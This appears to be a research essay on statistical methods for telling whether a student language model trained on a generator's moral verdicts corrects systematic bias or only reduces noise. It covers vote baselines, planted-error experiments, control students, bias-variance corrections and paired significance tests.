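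De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues then tested the model on other material. They also tried the untrained model with four carefully chosen examples in its prompt.

| Measure | Before training | After training | Untrained, with four examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% | 2.1% |
| Sides with the narrator, whichever party narrates | 45.3% | 44.0% | 26.8% |
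| Accepts the user's framing | 5.2% | 7.5% | 29.0% |
| Picks the right moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% | not tested |

The first row measures noise from the order of the options in 680 ambiguous scenarios. This noise fell by more than half, but that can't count as a gain in accuracy because the scenarios have no agreed right answer. The model became less steady when it compared arguments that people had written. Its preference changed with their order in 38.5% of pairs, up from 29.9% before training.

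The second row uses everyday conflicts told from both sides, and a model fails if it sides with the narrator each time. If exactly one party is at fault in each conflict, the minimum error is 22%, which is half the failure rate, as with mirrored frames. Training left the failure rate almost unchanged. For the third row, the model judged whether its own replies accepted the user's assumptions, which could be unreliable. Scores from a larger Gemma model for the same replies also showed an increase, of 4.3 points. The two models' scores often differed on individual replies, so the direction of the change is more trustworthy than its size.

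The fables provide the clearest test of accuracy because each has a reference moral among five options. The 3.1-point drop in accuracy is probably not sampling error (the 95% interval runs from 1.5 to 4.8). De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues didn't measure how much the model's answers to each fable varied before and after training, so we can't tell whether a steadier model simply lost some answers it used to get right by luck. Total error rose on the fables, while order effects fell on the ambiguous scenarios.

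Training mostly changed how the answers sounded. The model used "must" and "should" much more often and words such as "because" and "though" less often. Its replies to people seeking advice also became far more direct. It accepted the user's framing more often too, and De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model trained to reach firm verdicts may do this because starting from the user's premises is the easiest way to reach one. They haven't tested this, but the prompted model's results are consistent with it. That model was the most direct and the steadiest of all, and it accepted the user's framing in 29% of cases.

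Two further training runs also made the model's verdicts steadier without improving its judgment. One used invented dilemmas, and the other also trained the model's hidden reasoning. In both, the verdicts favored the narrator about 4 points more often than in the main run. The evidence still comes from one small model and a single run of each version.

This set-up differs from distillation, which limits what it can show about students. One model produced the answers, judged them and learned from the result, and its judgments changed during training. It had no separate, finished generator to learn from and no second model's pretraining to draw on. It also learned from preferences between arguments rather than by imitating verdicts.

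The closest parallel is the mathematics models that trained on their own majority answers, which were often right. Gemma's training instead rewarded whichever argument the model preferred, so a persuasive case for the wrong verdict could receive as much reward as one for the right verdict.

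## Which experiments tell the two apart?

Suppose an experimenter collects one verdict from the generator on each of the 100 example cases, trains a student, and finds that the student is right on more than a third of the cases the generator got wrong. The generator would do just as well on a second try, so this result doesn't show that the student has better judgment. The generator's first set of answers contains 36.5 errors on average. If it answers every case again, it gets about 14 of the cases it missed right, or 38%.

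The second set of answers is no more accurate than the first, because the generator also gets about 14 cases wrong that it had right before. An experimenter who checks only the earlier mistakes doesn't see these new mistakes. A student that always gives the modal verdict corrects slightly fewer mistakes than the second try, 13 instead of 14. It is more accurate only because it gets 6.5 of the previously right cases wrong instead of 14.

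Looking only at repeated mistakes reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. On average, the generator gets between six and seven of the 100 cases wrong in all ten answers, and an eleventh answer would be right on about 7% of those cases.

### A vote as the baseline

A fairer test compares the student with the generator's majority vote over many samples. The experimenter works out the accuracy that the vote approaches as the number of samples grows, and compares the student's accuracy with it. Goldberg used psychologists' averaged judgments as an early baseline of this kind, and Yue and Vance used a vote of 32 samples for factual questions.

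On the 100 cases, the vote's accuracy rises from 63.5% with one sample towards 70% as more samples are added. A student that scores clearly above 70% must have corrected some systematic errors, because the generator could not get there with any number of samples. A student that scores between 63.5% and 70% may only have reduced noise. One that scores below 63.5% has lost some of the generator's accuracy in training.

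An experimenter could easily stop sampling too soon, because the vote hardly improves between three and 11 samples and may appear to have levelled off near 67%. A student that scores 69% would then seem to have corrected systematic errors, although noise reduction alone could account for its whole gain.

The vote should also cover every wording the developer used for the training data. Otherwise a student that has averaged over the wordings could beat the vote on a single wording and seem to have corrected an error the generator makes every time.

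Training lets a student pool the generator's verdicts on similar cases, while even a fair vote treats each case separately. To test how much this pooling matters, the experimenter can write several close variants of some test cases and have the generator vote across all the variants of each case. If this wider vote matches the student, the student's advantage probably came from averaging over related cases rather than from knowledge of its own.

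Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, distinguish three standards for "beating the source" when there are several generators: beating the combined supervisors, beating the best single one, and matching a student trained on correct labels. They prove that meeting one of these standards doesn't imply meeting another.

A student whose score exactly matches the averaged generator's may still have done more than reduce noise. If it learned the right verdict on the ten cases the generator nearly always gets wrong, and the wrong verdict on ten cases where the generator is right 60% of the time, it would score 70%. Only comparing their verdicts case by case would show that the student had corrected some errors and introduced others.

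### Cases the generator usually gets wrong

To make that comparison, the experimenter samples the generator many times on each test case, records its most common verdict, and sorts the cases by whether that verdict matches the reference. The student then answers the same cases. Where the generator's most common verdict is wrong, a student that has only reduced noise will also be wrong, but one that has corrected some of the generator's biases will get some right.

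*MuDD* (2026), a study of lie detection, makes a similar comparison. Its students judged video or audio and learned from a teacher that used physiological signals. The study counts the cases that students got right only after this training and the cases they got right only before it, and splits both counts by whether the teacher was right. Both kinds of student gained more cases than they lost. The teacher was wrong on eight of the 13 cases that the audio student lost, which suggests that the student had copied some of its teacher's errors.

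To test for correction, we need to count both the wrong verdicts a student fixes and the right ones it spoils. Suppose the generator's modal verdict is wrong on 30 of 100 cases, and a student departs from it on a random 20%. With only two possible verdicts, every departure from a wrong verdict fixes it, so the student fixes about six of the 30 wrong verdicts. It also spoils about 14 of the 70 right ones. A student shows evidence of correction only if it departs from the generator at a higher rate where the generator is wrong than where it is right. Burns and colleagues measured their students' agreement with the supervisor separately for cases where the supervisor was right and cases where it was wrong.

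Departure rates can also differ because the generator's answers vary more in one group of cases than in another. A student that memorises one sampled verdict per case has no information beyond the generator's answers, yet it departs from the modal verdict on 22% of the cases where that verdict is wrong and on 19% of those where it is right. Comparing cases with similar splits is therefore safer, for example cases where the generator gives the right verdict about 70% of the time and cases where it gives the same wrong verdict about as often.

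The sorting needs many samples. If the experimenter uses 11 per case, about 33 of the 100 cases will seem to have a wrong modal verdict, but in about five of them the majority of samples will be wrong only by chance. A student that always gives the true modal verdict would be right on those five and seem to have corrected 15% of the generator's systematic errors. With 101 samples per case, this apparent correction falls to about 1%.

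Hägele and colleagues found that 30 samples per question gave them stable estimates of bias and variance, but a majority vote over about that many samples still picks the less likely answer roughly 13% of the time when the generator's answers split 60–40. The experimenter should put cases too close to call in a separate group. The experimenter should also score the generator on a second batch of samples, because the vote used to identify the cases it gets wrong will always score zero on those cases.

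None of these experiments works without reference verdicts. Li and Cai give an example in which the same supervisor's labels and the same student are compatible with two different sets of right answers. The student's squared error is lower than the supervisor's by 3 under one set and higher by 1 under the other. The labels and the student's answers are the same in both cases, so in at least one of them, any method without correct labels will be wrong at least half the time about whether the student improved on the supervisor. Likewise, when a student's moral verdicts differ from its supervisor's, the changes that one panel of experts counts as corrections could be errors according to another panel.

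### Mirrored frames outside the training data

Mirrored frames require less agreement about the right answers, because a model that favours opposite outcomes in two equivalent versions of a case must be wrong in one of them. The experimenter keeps both versions of each case in a collection, such as Lee and colleagues' 218 pairs, out of the training data. The generator and the student then answer both versions many times. A pair counts as a contradiction if a model's most common answers to the two versions favour opposite outcomes.

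The comparison needs to use modal answers because noise reduction alone can make an omission bias look larger or smaller, even when the student has learned nothing new. Suppose that, for the injured deer, the generator favours a quick death 30% of the time when that requires a "yes" and 90% of the time when it requires a "no". It then answers "no" to both questions in 63% of pairs of samples. A student that has only reduced noise always answers "no" to both, so its preference for inaction seems to have grown. If the generator instead favours a quick death 60% and 90% of the time, it answers "no" to both in 36% of pairs. The noise-free student never does, so its preference for inaction seems to have shrunk.

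A noise-free student should contradict itself on the same pairs where the generator's modal answers contradict each other. If the student contradicts itself on fewer pairs, it has probably corrected part of the framing effect. The experimenter should count pairs with two "yes" answers as well as pairs with two "no" answers, because a student could switch from a bias toward "no" to a bias toward "yes".

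A consistent student can still be wrong, so the experimenter also needs a reference verdict on which outcome is better, though not a separate one for each frame. It helps to report the results with and without the pairs that involve killing, since some people don't regard the two versions in those pairs as equivalent.

Huang's comparison of words with letters showed that the format of the questions can also produce the effect. If a student's answers contradict each other only in the format of its training data, it has probably learned a habit of answering. If the contradictions also appear in its free-form advice, the problem more likely lies in how it judges inaction.

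### Planting known errors

In all of these designs, the experimenter has to infer which of the generator's errors are random. The experimenter can also create random and systematic errors deliberately, by taking cases with agreed verdicts, making two copies, and putting the same number of wrong labels in each. The wrong labels are random in one copy and follow a rule in the other, such as reversing the verdict on every case where someone causes harm by failing to act. A separate student then learns from each copy, and both answer new cases.

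Suppose 20% of the cases concern harm by omission, so both sets of labels are 80% accurate. A student that averages over similar cases should recover nearly all the right verdicts if the errors are random. It should learn the rule if the errors follow one, and so get nearly every new omission case wrong and the other cases right.

An image-recognition experiment in *Understanding Self-Distillation in the Presence of Label Noise* (Das and Sanghavi, 2023) offers a model for this design. Das and Sanghavi corrupted some of the labels on a set of photographs, trained a teacher on them, and then trained a student with the same architecture on the teacher's predictions. They used three kinds of corruption. Random corruption changed a label to any other category. "Hierarchical" corruption changed it only within a group of similar categories, so that a shark might become a trout. "Adversarial" corruption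 changed it to one of the five categories most confusing to a teacher trained on clean labels. The table shows how many percentage points the student gained over its teacher, averaged over three runs.

| Photographs | No wrong labels | 50% wrong, random | 50% wrong, structured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech-256 | 0.0 | 8.5 | 5.8 (adversarial) |
| CIFAR-100 | −0.2 | 2.1 | 4.2 (hierarchical) |
| Food-101 | −0.4 | 1.1 | 1.9 (adversarial) |

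The students gained nothing when the labels were clean, and gained more as the share of wrong labels grew. On two of the three collections they gained more from structured errors than from random ones, probably because the structured errors were still partly random. Half the sharks kept the label "shark", and the rest were spread over four other kinds of fish, so the right label was still the most common. A moral version of the experiment has to reverse every label in some recognisable class of cases, or it will only compare two kinds of noise.

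The share of wrong labels also affects whether an experiment can tell the two apart. Das and Sanghavi prove that, in a simplified yes/no task, a student can be right on every case while its teacher repeats all the random errors. With one choice of settings, their proof covers error rates between about 38% and 46%. With few enough errors, the teacher has already averaged them away, and with too many, the student fails as well. *Prediction-Only Distillation in Linear and Logistic Regression* (2026) proves that a student trained only on the teacher's predictions fails once the share of wrong labels passes a limit below one half, because too many of each case's neighbours then carry wrong labels. In an experiment close to that limit, both kinds of planted error would survive and look alike.

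Burns and colleagues planted errors that come closer to the moral version. They trained simple classifiers on a language model's internal features, using science questions. When the supervisor used only some of the student's features, the student could copy it exactly and hardly improved on it. When they replaced the supervisor's labels with equally accurate ones whose errors were random, the student did much better than its labels. They then added random errors to the labels of a supervisor the student could copy. The student removed the random errors but kept the systematic ones, so it ended up close to the supervisor's original accuracy.

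In a further test, Burns and colleagues trained whole language models on several sets of labels with equal accuracy. The wrong labels fell on the longest questions in one set, on the shortest in another, and on random questions in another. The students' accuracy varied widely between the sets. Students quickly learned to make mistakes on long questions, whereas with random errors their accuracy often kept improving throughout training. Li and Cai describe two theoretical situations in which the supervisors have the same average squared error of 5, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other, depending on whether the student can represent the supervisors' largest errors.

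If the student trained on rule-based errors gets many omission cases right, its pretraining may have kept it from learning the rule. Alternatively, it may have failed to distinguish omissions from acts, so that the planted errors acted like noise. To check, the experimenter can train another copy of the model to label cases as acts or omissions. If that copy succeeds, the student could probably have learned the rule.

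The two sets of labels should also contain the same share of "yes" verdicts. Reversing every omission case could change that share, and the student might then give more "no" verdicts for a reason unrelated to omissions. A student that copies a planted rule might still correct subtler errors in a generator's verdicts, because a planted rule is usually simpler than a real bias.

### Control students

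A student might improve for reasons other than the content of the generator's verdicts. Control students help measure how much of the gain comes from these other sources, much as Dawes's randomly weighted formulas showed how much can come from the form of the model alone.

The simplest control is the student's base model, before any training on the generator's verdicts. If the base model already beats the averaged generator, the student's better verdicts may come from abilities it had before this training. In chess puzzles, Burns and colleagues found that students trained by much weaker supervisors sometimes did worse than the same models without that training. Comparing such a student only with its supervisor would make harmful training look like an improvement. The base model can be hard to test fairly, though, because it may be capable of the right verdict but fail to give it in the required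 format. A few worked examples in its prompt, with verdicts balanced between "yes" and "no", should reduce this problem.

Another control is a student trained on the same cases with their verdicts shuffled at random, so that the verdicts carry no information about individual cases. This student still learns the format and the overall share of "yes" answers. If 60% of the verdicts are "yes", it may learn to say "yes" every time, which would score 60% on a test with the same proportions. A test with equal numbers of each verdict removes that advantage.

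Such gains are a real possibility. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which models improved under imperfect or even spurious rewards. If the shuffled student improves as much as the main one, the generator's moral verdicts probably didn't cause the improvement.

A third control is a student trained on the generator's majority verdicts, each taken over many samples, so its labels contain almost no sampling noise. If this student still scores above the averaged generator on new cases, removing sampling noise from the labels can't be the reason. If this student and the main student both match the averaged generator, the main student probably improved by learning the generator's usual verdicts from noisy samples.

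Majority labels can be wrong, especially on contested cases. *Simplify, Agree, Distill* (2026) reports on 9,218 mathematics problems where the most common of Qwen3 4B's eight answers had at most three-quarters of the votes. In 28% of them, no answer had even half the votes. In the rest, the most common answer was right only 69% of the time. The majority-label student is a useful control for noise, but to find out how well it could have done with better labels, the experimenter also needs a student trained on reference verdicts.

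### A full protocol

No published study seems to have run this combination of comparisons on moral verdicts. Among studies of moral distillation, Chakraborty and colleagues come fairly close, since they report the student's accuracy before and after training. But they don't appear to have compared the student with an averaged generator, or to have used shuffled verdicts or planted errors. They also filtered the generators' reasoning before training, which can improve the training data in ways that repeated sampling would not.

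Burns and colleagues may have planted errors in moral data. They describe making the altered labels for each of their datasets, including the four from ETHICS, but they hid the dataset names in their plots, so readers can't identify the moral results. The protocol below therefore combines methods from image recognition, mathematics, science questions and lie detection, and nobody has shown that it works equally well for moral verdicts.

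The experimenter needs five sets of cases, none of which overlap:

- 4,000 ordinary dilemmas for training, which don't need reference verdicts.
- 1,000 similar dilemmas for testing, with reference verdicts from a panel, half of them "yes".
- 4,000 clear cases with agreed verdicts for the planted errors, 800 of which concern harm by omission.
- 500 more clear cases for testing the students trained on planted errors, 100 of which concern omissions.
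- 200 pairs of mirrored frames.

Six kinds of student start from the same base model.

| Student | Training verdicts |
|---|---|
| Main | One sampled verdict on each of the 4,000 dilemmas |
| Majority | The generator's majority verdict from 101 samples on each dilemma |
| Shuffled | The main student's verdicts, reassigned at random |
| Clean | The agreed verdicts on the 4,000 clear cases |
| Random errors | The agreed verdicts, with 800 reversed at random |
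| Rule-based errors | The agreed verdicts, with all 800 omission cases reversed |

The experimenter should train each kind of student several times, because students trained the same way can still differ. Cui and Pei trained 1,000 students at each level of noise, but their models were tiny and predicted house prices. Five runs of each kind, or 30 in all, would be more realistic for language models.

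The length of training should not depend on the reference verdicts. When Burns and colleagues used the true labels to choose when to stop training, their students recovered 15 percentage points more of the gap on language tasks than they did at the end of training. A student selected that way has received outside information about the right answers. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by reporting accuracy after a fixed amount of training.

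The generator answers each test dilemma 202 times, 101 for sorting the dilemmas and 101 for scoring, and each mirrored frame 101 times. With the majority labels, this comes to about 650,000 short answers, fewer than half the requests that Huang made for one study of yes/no bias. The base model and the students also answer the test dilemmas repeatedly, so that the experimenter can estimate the verdict each model gives most often.

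To illustrate the possible results, suppose the 1,000 test dilemmas are equivalent to ten copies of the 100-case example. A "noise only" student always gives the generator's most common verdict. A "bias corrected" student varies as much as the generator, but is right 95% of the time on the 100 dilemmas where the generator is right 5% of the time. A student with both improvements always gives the right verdict on those 100 dilemmas and the generator's most common verdict on the rest.

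| | Generator | Noise only | Bias corrected | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single verdicts right | 635 | 700 | 725 | 800 |
| Modal verdicts right | 700 | 700 | 800 | 800 |
| Right answers lost to noise | 65 | 0 | 75 | 0 |
| Wrong modal verdicts fixed, of 300 | – | 0 | 100 | 100 |

The first row can't separate the explanations, because a score of 700 or 725 could arise in many ways. The second row can, because it leaves out the noise in both models. The third row is the difference between the first two, and gives the net cost of each model's noise. The student's total gain is then the sum of two parts:

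gain in single verdicts = gain in modal verdicts + reduction in right answers lost to noise

The student that does both gains 165, of which 100 comes from corrected bias and 65 from reduced noise. The student that only corrects bias gains the same 100 but loses 10, for a net gain of 90. It loses the 10 because its noise causes slightly more mistakes than the generator's, since a stray answer on the corrected dilemmas is now usually wrong.

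In the mirrored-frames test, a student that only reduces noise should contradict itself on the same pairs where the generator's modal verdicts conflict. In the planted-errors test, it should get nearly all 100 omission cases wrong after training on the rule-based errors. A student that corrects biases should do better on at least one of these tests, though not necessarily both, since it may correct errors about facts and still share the generator's attitude to inaction.

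Real results will be less clear-cut. Suppose the main student gets 690 single verdicts and 720 modal verdicts right. It has gained 55 single verdicts over the generator, 20 from better modal verdicts and 35 from reduced noise. Suppose it also fixed 60 of the generator's wrong modal verdicts and spoiled 40 of the right ones. Its modal verdict then differs from the generator's on 20% of the cases where the generator was usually wrong, and on about 6% of the others. If this difference persists among cases where the generator's verdicts were similarly split, the student has probably corrected some systematic errors, but it has also introduced new ones.

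The controls help explain where the 60 repairs came from. If the base model was already right on 50 of them, the student's pretraining is the most likely source, and training on the generator's verdicts did not overwrite what it had learned there. If the base model was wrong on most of them, the student may have pooled the generator's verdicts on related dilemmas. The experimenter can test this by taking a vote of the generator's verdicts across close variants of each dilemma.

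The planted errors show whether the experiment could have detected a difference. If the student trained on random errors does much worse than the clean student, this kind of training doesn't remove even errors known to be random. Poor performance by the main student would then be little evidence about the generator, and the experimenter should change the amount of data or the length of training before trying again.

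## Which statistics are needed, and how many samples?

An experimenter can't see a generator's probabilities and has to estimate squared bias from a limited number of verdicts, which makes it look larger than it is on average. Suppose a generator gives the reference verdict 90% of the time, so its squared bias is 0.01. Ten samples will usually contain more or fewer than nine right verdicts. Squaring makes these errors positive, so they don't cancel, and the estimate averages 0.019, almost twice the true value.

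### Correcting the squared bias

Let y be 1 if the reference verdict is "yes" and 0 if it is "no". The generator says "yes" with probability g, and the experimenter finds a share q of "yes" answers in k samples. The obvious estimate of the squared bias is (q − y)². Statisticians call this a plug-in estimate, because it puts the observed share in place of the unknown probability. Over many repetitions of the experiment,

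average of (q − y)² = (g − y)² + g(1 − g)/k

The first term on the right is the true squared bias. The second is the variance of a share calculated from k samples, and it has to come off. Nobody knows g, but q(1 − q) averages g(1 − g) × (k − 1)/k, so dividing it by k − 1 gives the right amount on average:

corrected squared bias = (q − y)² − q(1 − q)/(k − 1)

If the reference is "yes" and three of ten samples say "yes", the plug-in estimate of the squared bias is 0.49. Subtracting the correction of 0.21/9, or about 0.023, leaves about 0.467. Adding the same amount to the variance raises it from 0.21 to about 0.233. The two corrected parts still add up to 0.70, the share of wrong verdicts.

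Squared bias is the chance that two independent samples are both wrong, and the corrected figure is the share of pairs of samples in which both are wrong. If seven of ten answers are wrong, both answers are wrong in 21 of the 45 pairs, which gives 0.467.

Weather forecasters have the same problem when they run a model several times and count how many runs predict rain. Ferro's *Fair scores for ensemble forecasts* gives the same correction in different notation and explains why it matters for comparisons. Without the correction, the score rewards overconfidence. For example, if rain has a 25% chance, a forecaster with two runs gets the best average score when the runs never predict rain.

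A steady student gains the same unfair advantage over its generator. With three samples per case, the plug-in estimate of the generator's squared bias in the 100-case example averages 27.2 points, while the true value is 22.5. The estimate for a student that never varies is not inflated. If such a student's true squared bias were 25 points, it would seem to have corrected some of the generator's bias when it had added to it.

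Kohavi and Wolpert had already shown in *Bias Plus Variance Decomposition for Zero-One Loss Functions* that estimates based on raw frequencies are biased, and how to correct them. The correction matters less with more samples. Hägele and colleagues use the uncorrected plug-in formula for coding tasks, but with 30 runs per task it adds only a thirtieth of the variance to the squared bias. A thirtieth of the variance on the 100 cases would be about half a point.

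### Extrapolating to unlimited samples

The same algebra gives a way to read the bias off a graph. If the experimenter averages k samples per case and scores the average instead of a single verdict, then

squared error of the average = squared bias + variance/k

The error forms a straight line when plotted against 1/k. The slope is the variance, and the intercept at 1/k = 0 is the squared bias. For the 100 cases, the error is 0.365 at k = 1 and 0.253 at k = 5. The line through those two points has an intercept of 0.225, which matches the squared bias in the original table.

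In *The effect of ensemble size on verification measures for binary-event forecasts*, Ferro uses this relation to convert a score from one number of runs to another. An experimenter could use it to estimate how a generator sampled nine times and a student sampled five times would compare if both had unlimited samples. The conversion assumes that the samples are interchangeable and that the distribution they come from stays the same during sampling. GPT-4o's answers to Himmelreich's trolley prompt would violate the second assumption, because the rate of "yes" halved within nine days. The method also suits squared error better than the logarithmic version of the split, because Ferro reports that unbiased estimates of logarithmic scores exist only for ensembles no larger than the one tested.

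Hägele and colleagues checked the relation on the language model o4-mini. They collected 320 answers to every question in GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and each answer gave a probability for every option. They averaged these probabilities in groups of up to 32 answers and compared ten non-overlapping groups of each size. The variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, and the bias stayed the same. With the logarithmic version, the bias fell slightly, which they attribute to the tiny constant in that version.

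The algebra guarantees this result for independent samples, so the experiment is mainly a check that the answers behaved independently.

Accuracy under a majority vote doesn't follow a straight line, so this shortcut fails for it. On the 100 cases, a line through the error rates for one and three samples would predict an eventual accuracy of about 67% instead of 70%.

### The difference between two kinds of double answer

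With mirrored frames, noise can look like a preference for inaction. Let a be the chance that a model answers "no" in the first frame and b the chance that it answers "no" in the second. If the answers are independent, it answers "no" to both with probability ab and "yes" to both with probability (1 − a)(1 − b). Subtracting the action rate from the omission rate gives

ab − (1 − a)(1 − b) = a + b − 1

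If a model answers by flipping a coin, a and b are both 0.5. It answers "no" to both questions in 25% of pairs and "yes" to both in another 25%, so the difference is zero. The 25% rate of "no" to both would, on its own, look like a substantial omission bias.

In the case of the injured deer, the model picks a quick death with probability 1 − a when that requires a "yes" and with probability b when it requires a "no". The difference, a + b − 1, measures how much more often the model picks an outcome when doing nothing brings it about. This remains true if the answers aren't independent, although the separate rates then change.

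By this measure, the single answers that Lee and colleagues collected on 218 pairs put Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 17 points towards inaction and Gemini 2.0 Flash at 16 points towards action. Grok 4.3 is at about 3 points towards action, well within its margin of error of roughly 7 points.

The difference alone is still not enough to tell whether a student has become more or less biased than its generator. Suppose the generator answers "no" 60% of the time in both frames. Its omission rate is 36% and its action rate is 16%, so the difference is 0.2. A student that always gives the more common answer says "no" every time, so its difference is 1, and noise reduction alone has multiplied the measured bias by five.

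Huang offers a way to deal with this. The method first estimates how strongly a model favours a course of action from numerical ratings, on a scale θ from −1 to 1. It then fits two numbers to the yes/no answers:

chance of choosing the course = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ ± m)/s))

Here m is how far the form of the question shifts the model's preference, and s is how gradually its answers change from "no" to "yes" as the preference grows. The sign in front of m depends on which form of the question the model gets. Huang applied the formula to the choice of answer word and the order of the options, but it could also describe mirrored frames.

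With θ at 0, m at 0.1 and s at 0.25, the two chances are 60% and 40%, as for the generator above. If s falls to 0.01 and m stays the same, they become practically 100% and 0%. When the model has a clear preference, with θ at 0.5, the chances start at 92% and 83%, and the same fall in s raises both to practically 100%. Noise reduction can therefore enlarge a framing effect in close cases and hide it in clear ones. A student has corrected some of the effect if m is smaller, regardless of s.

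Huang's results include three models with almost no measured bias, for three different reasons. GPT-5.4-mini with reasoning off was close to undecided on 17 of 18 dilemmas and still hardly moved, so it seems robust. Gemini 3 Flash was close to undecided on only three dilemmas, and the fit suggests two sizeable effects in opposite directions. Claude Opus 5 at its maximum reasoning setting was so decisive that the data could not give a precise estimate of m. A steady student is likely to have the same problem as Opus 5, and the remedy is to include more dilemmas on which the student is close to undecided.

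### Noise that persists and noise that doesn't

An average difference can also be near zero because effects that favour action in some cases cancel effects that favour inaction in others. Squaring each case's difference before averaging prevents this cancellation, but it also makes noise look like bias, as it did for a single verdict. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) corrects for this in a study of probability judgments.

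Potash asked seven models how likely a claim was to be true, given some records about its source. In separate conversations, the models estimated how likely the source was to be careful, and how likely the claim was to be true if the source was careful or careless. If a model's estimates are 80% that the source is careful, 70% that the claim is true if so, and 40% if not, its direct answer should be 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.4, or 64%. The gap between the direct answer and this figure measures the model's inconsistency. Potash expresses the gap in log-odds, where 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points for probabilities near 50%.

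For some questions, the models answered three wordings. If a model is merely unstable, its gaps scatter around zero as the wording changes. If its judgments conflict, the gaps stay on one side. Potash estimates the two parts as follows:

noise² = average, over questions, of the variance between the three gaps

persistent² = average, over questions, of (mean gap)² − noise²/3

The last term removes the noise that remains in an average of three wordings. It is the same correction as for squared bias, with wordings in place of samples.

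| Model | Mean gap | Rewording noise | Persistent gap (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.08 (0.02–0.13) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.00 (0.00–0.14) |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.27 (0.10–0.40) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.28 (0.10–0.40) |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.11 (0.00–0.25) |

The columns use different questions and different kinds of average, so they allow comparisons between models but not between columns. Gemini and GLM look alike in the first two columns, but Potash concludes that averaging several answers would remove most of GLM's inconsistency and not Gemini's. The intervals for their persistent gaps overlap, so the evidence for this difference is suggestive at best. The rewording noise includes ordinary sampling noise, since each wording got only one answer.

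The method also works for mirrored frames. Suppose the experimenter writes three wordings of one pair, samples each many times, and finds differences of 0.5, 0.2 and −0.1 between the frames. The mean difference is 0.2, and its square is 0.04. The variance between wordings is 0.09, which divided by the three wordings gives 0.03. Subtracting this from 0.04 leaves an estimate of 0.01 for the squared effect. One pair gives little information, but the average over 200 pairs would show whether a student had reduced the persistent part or only the noise.

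Potash splits the persistent part into a lean that all questions share and the spread of individual questions around it. In most of the models, nearly all of the persistent part was spread. For moral verdicts, a habit of answering "no" would appear as a lean, and a framing effect whose direction depends on the case would appear as spread. A student model could therefore lose the habit of answering "no" and still keep the errors that make up the spread.

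In every model, direct answers were less accurate on questions with larger gaps (rank correlations of 0.40 to 0.62). Some correlation is inevitable, because two conflicting answers can't both be right. Still, the result gives some reason to expect a generator's moral verdicts to be less reliable on cases where it contradicts itself.

### Variance components

Wording is only one thing that can vary. Generalizability theory, which psychologists developed for educational tests, handles several at once. In its simplest form it treats each answer as a sum:

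answer = overall average + effect of the case + effect of the wording + effect of that wording on that case + sampling noise

The experimenter crosses the factors, so that every case appears in every wording, and estimates how much variance each term contributes. A "decision study" then uses these estimates to choose a design. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), which concerns the brands that language models recommend, uses a decision study to determine whether an audit needs more repeats of each prompt or more models.

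Suppose the generator is right 90% of the time on half of all reasonable wordings of a case, as with the earlier wording A, and 30% of the time on the other half, as with wording B. The variance between wordings is 0.09, and the average sampling variance within a wording is 0.15. With W wordings and k samples of each, the variance of the overall average is 0.09/W + 0.15/(Wk). The table shows three ways to divide 100 requests between wordings and samples.

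| Wordings | Samples of each | Variance of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.0915 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.0105 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.0024 |

Repeating one wording a hundred times is by far the worst choice, because it gives a very precise result for that wording and almost no information about the others. Even the three wordings that Zhu used for the simulated grader give only an imprecise estimate of how much the wording matters.

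*How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) proposes a ratio that would suit comparisons of students and generators. It uses two components: how far models differ in the way they rank a set of outcomes, and how far a model's ranking changes with the measuring instrument, such as a rating scale or a forced choice. The ratio is the second component divided by the sum of both. It is near zero if the results describe the models, and near one if they describe particular pairings of model and instrument. If a student outscored its generator on one-word verdicts, the gain could be called moral only if the ratio were low. Huang's rating questions did well on a related measure. A single question preserved the order of the dilemmas with a coefficient of 0.79 to 0.97, depending on the model.

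In *Knowledge without Wisdom*, Hardy and Kim (2026) had 16 language models rate transcripts of primary-school mathematics lessons on seven aspects of teaching, using several prompts. They squared the difference between each rating and an estimate of how much the teacher's pupils had learned, then divided the variance of these squared errors into components for the model, the prompt, the aspect of teaching (the "item"), the transcript and their combinations.

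The choice of model accounted for about 7% of the variation, the choice of prompt for 2%, and their combination for another 2%. The combination of model, item and transcript accounted for 19%, the combination of model, prompt and transcript for 14%, and 24% was unexplained. Hardy and Kim conclude that switching models or rewriting prompts won't reliably fix the problem.

That conclusion is reasonable, but the 95% interval for the prompt's share runs from 0 to 58%, so the prompt could still have a large effect. The shares also describe only how the error varies, so if every model made the same large error on every transcript, it would not show up in them. For moral verdicts, it would be safer to divide up the variance in the verdicts themselves and compare their overall average with the reference separately. Hardy and Kim's second analysis partly addresses this problem by keeping the direction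 of each error. It gives a larger share to the combination of item and transcript, which suggests that the models often err in the same direction.

### Comparing the student with its generator

A student and its generator answer the same test cases, so the analysis should use this pairing. In the earlier example, the student corrects 60 of the generator's wrong modal verdicts on 1,000 dilemmas but gets 40 wrong that the generator had right, so its modal accuracy is 72%, compared with the generator's 70%. If we treat the two scores as coming from unrelated sets of dilemmas, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 32% of the time.

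McNemar's test ignores the 900 dilemmas on which both models are right or both wrong, since they don't show which model is more accurate. If the models were equally accurate, the other 100 would split like coin tosses, and a split at least as uneven as 60 to 40 would occur 5.7% of the time. That is much stronger evidence than 32% but still short of the usual 5% threshold. A student that fixed 20 verdicts and spoiled none would have the same net gain, but a split that uneven would occur by chance only about twice in a million trials. If the student fixed 6% of verdicts and spoiled 4%, the experimenter would need about 2,000 dilemmas to have an 80% chance of detecting the gain.

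The same data give much stronger evidence that the student departs from the generator selectively. It departs on 20% of the wrong modal verdicts and only 6% of the right ones, a difference that chance can't plausibly explain. It remains uncertain whether these departures raise accuracy overall.

Lee and colleagues used McNemar's test to compare each model's omission bias with and without special instructions. Testing eight models with four kinds of instruction took 32 comparisons, of which one or two would probably pass the 5% threshold by chance. They therefore applied Holm's correction, which tests the strongest result against a threshold of 5% divided by 32, the next against 5% divided by 31, and so on. An experimenter who tests several students against several references needs a similar correction.

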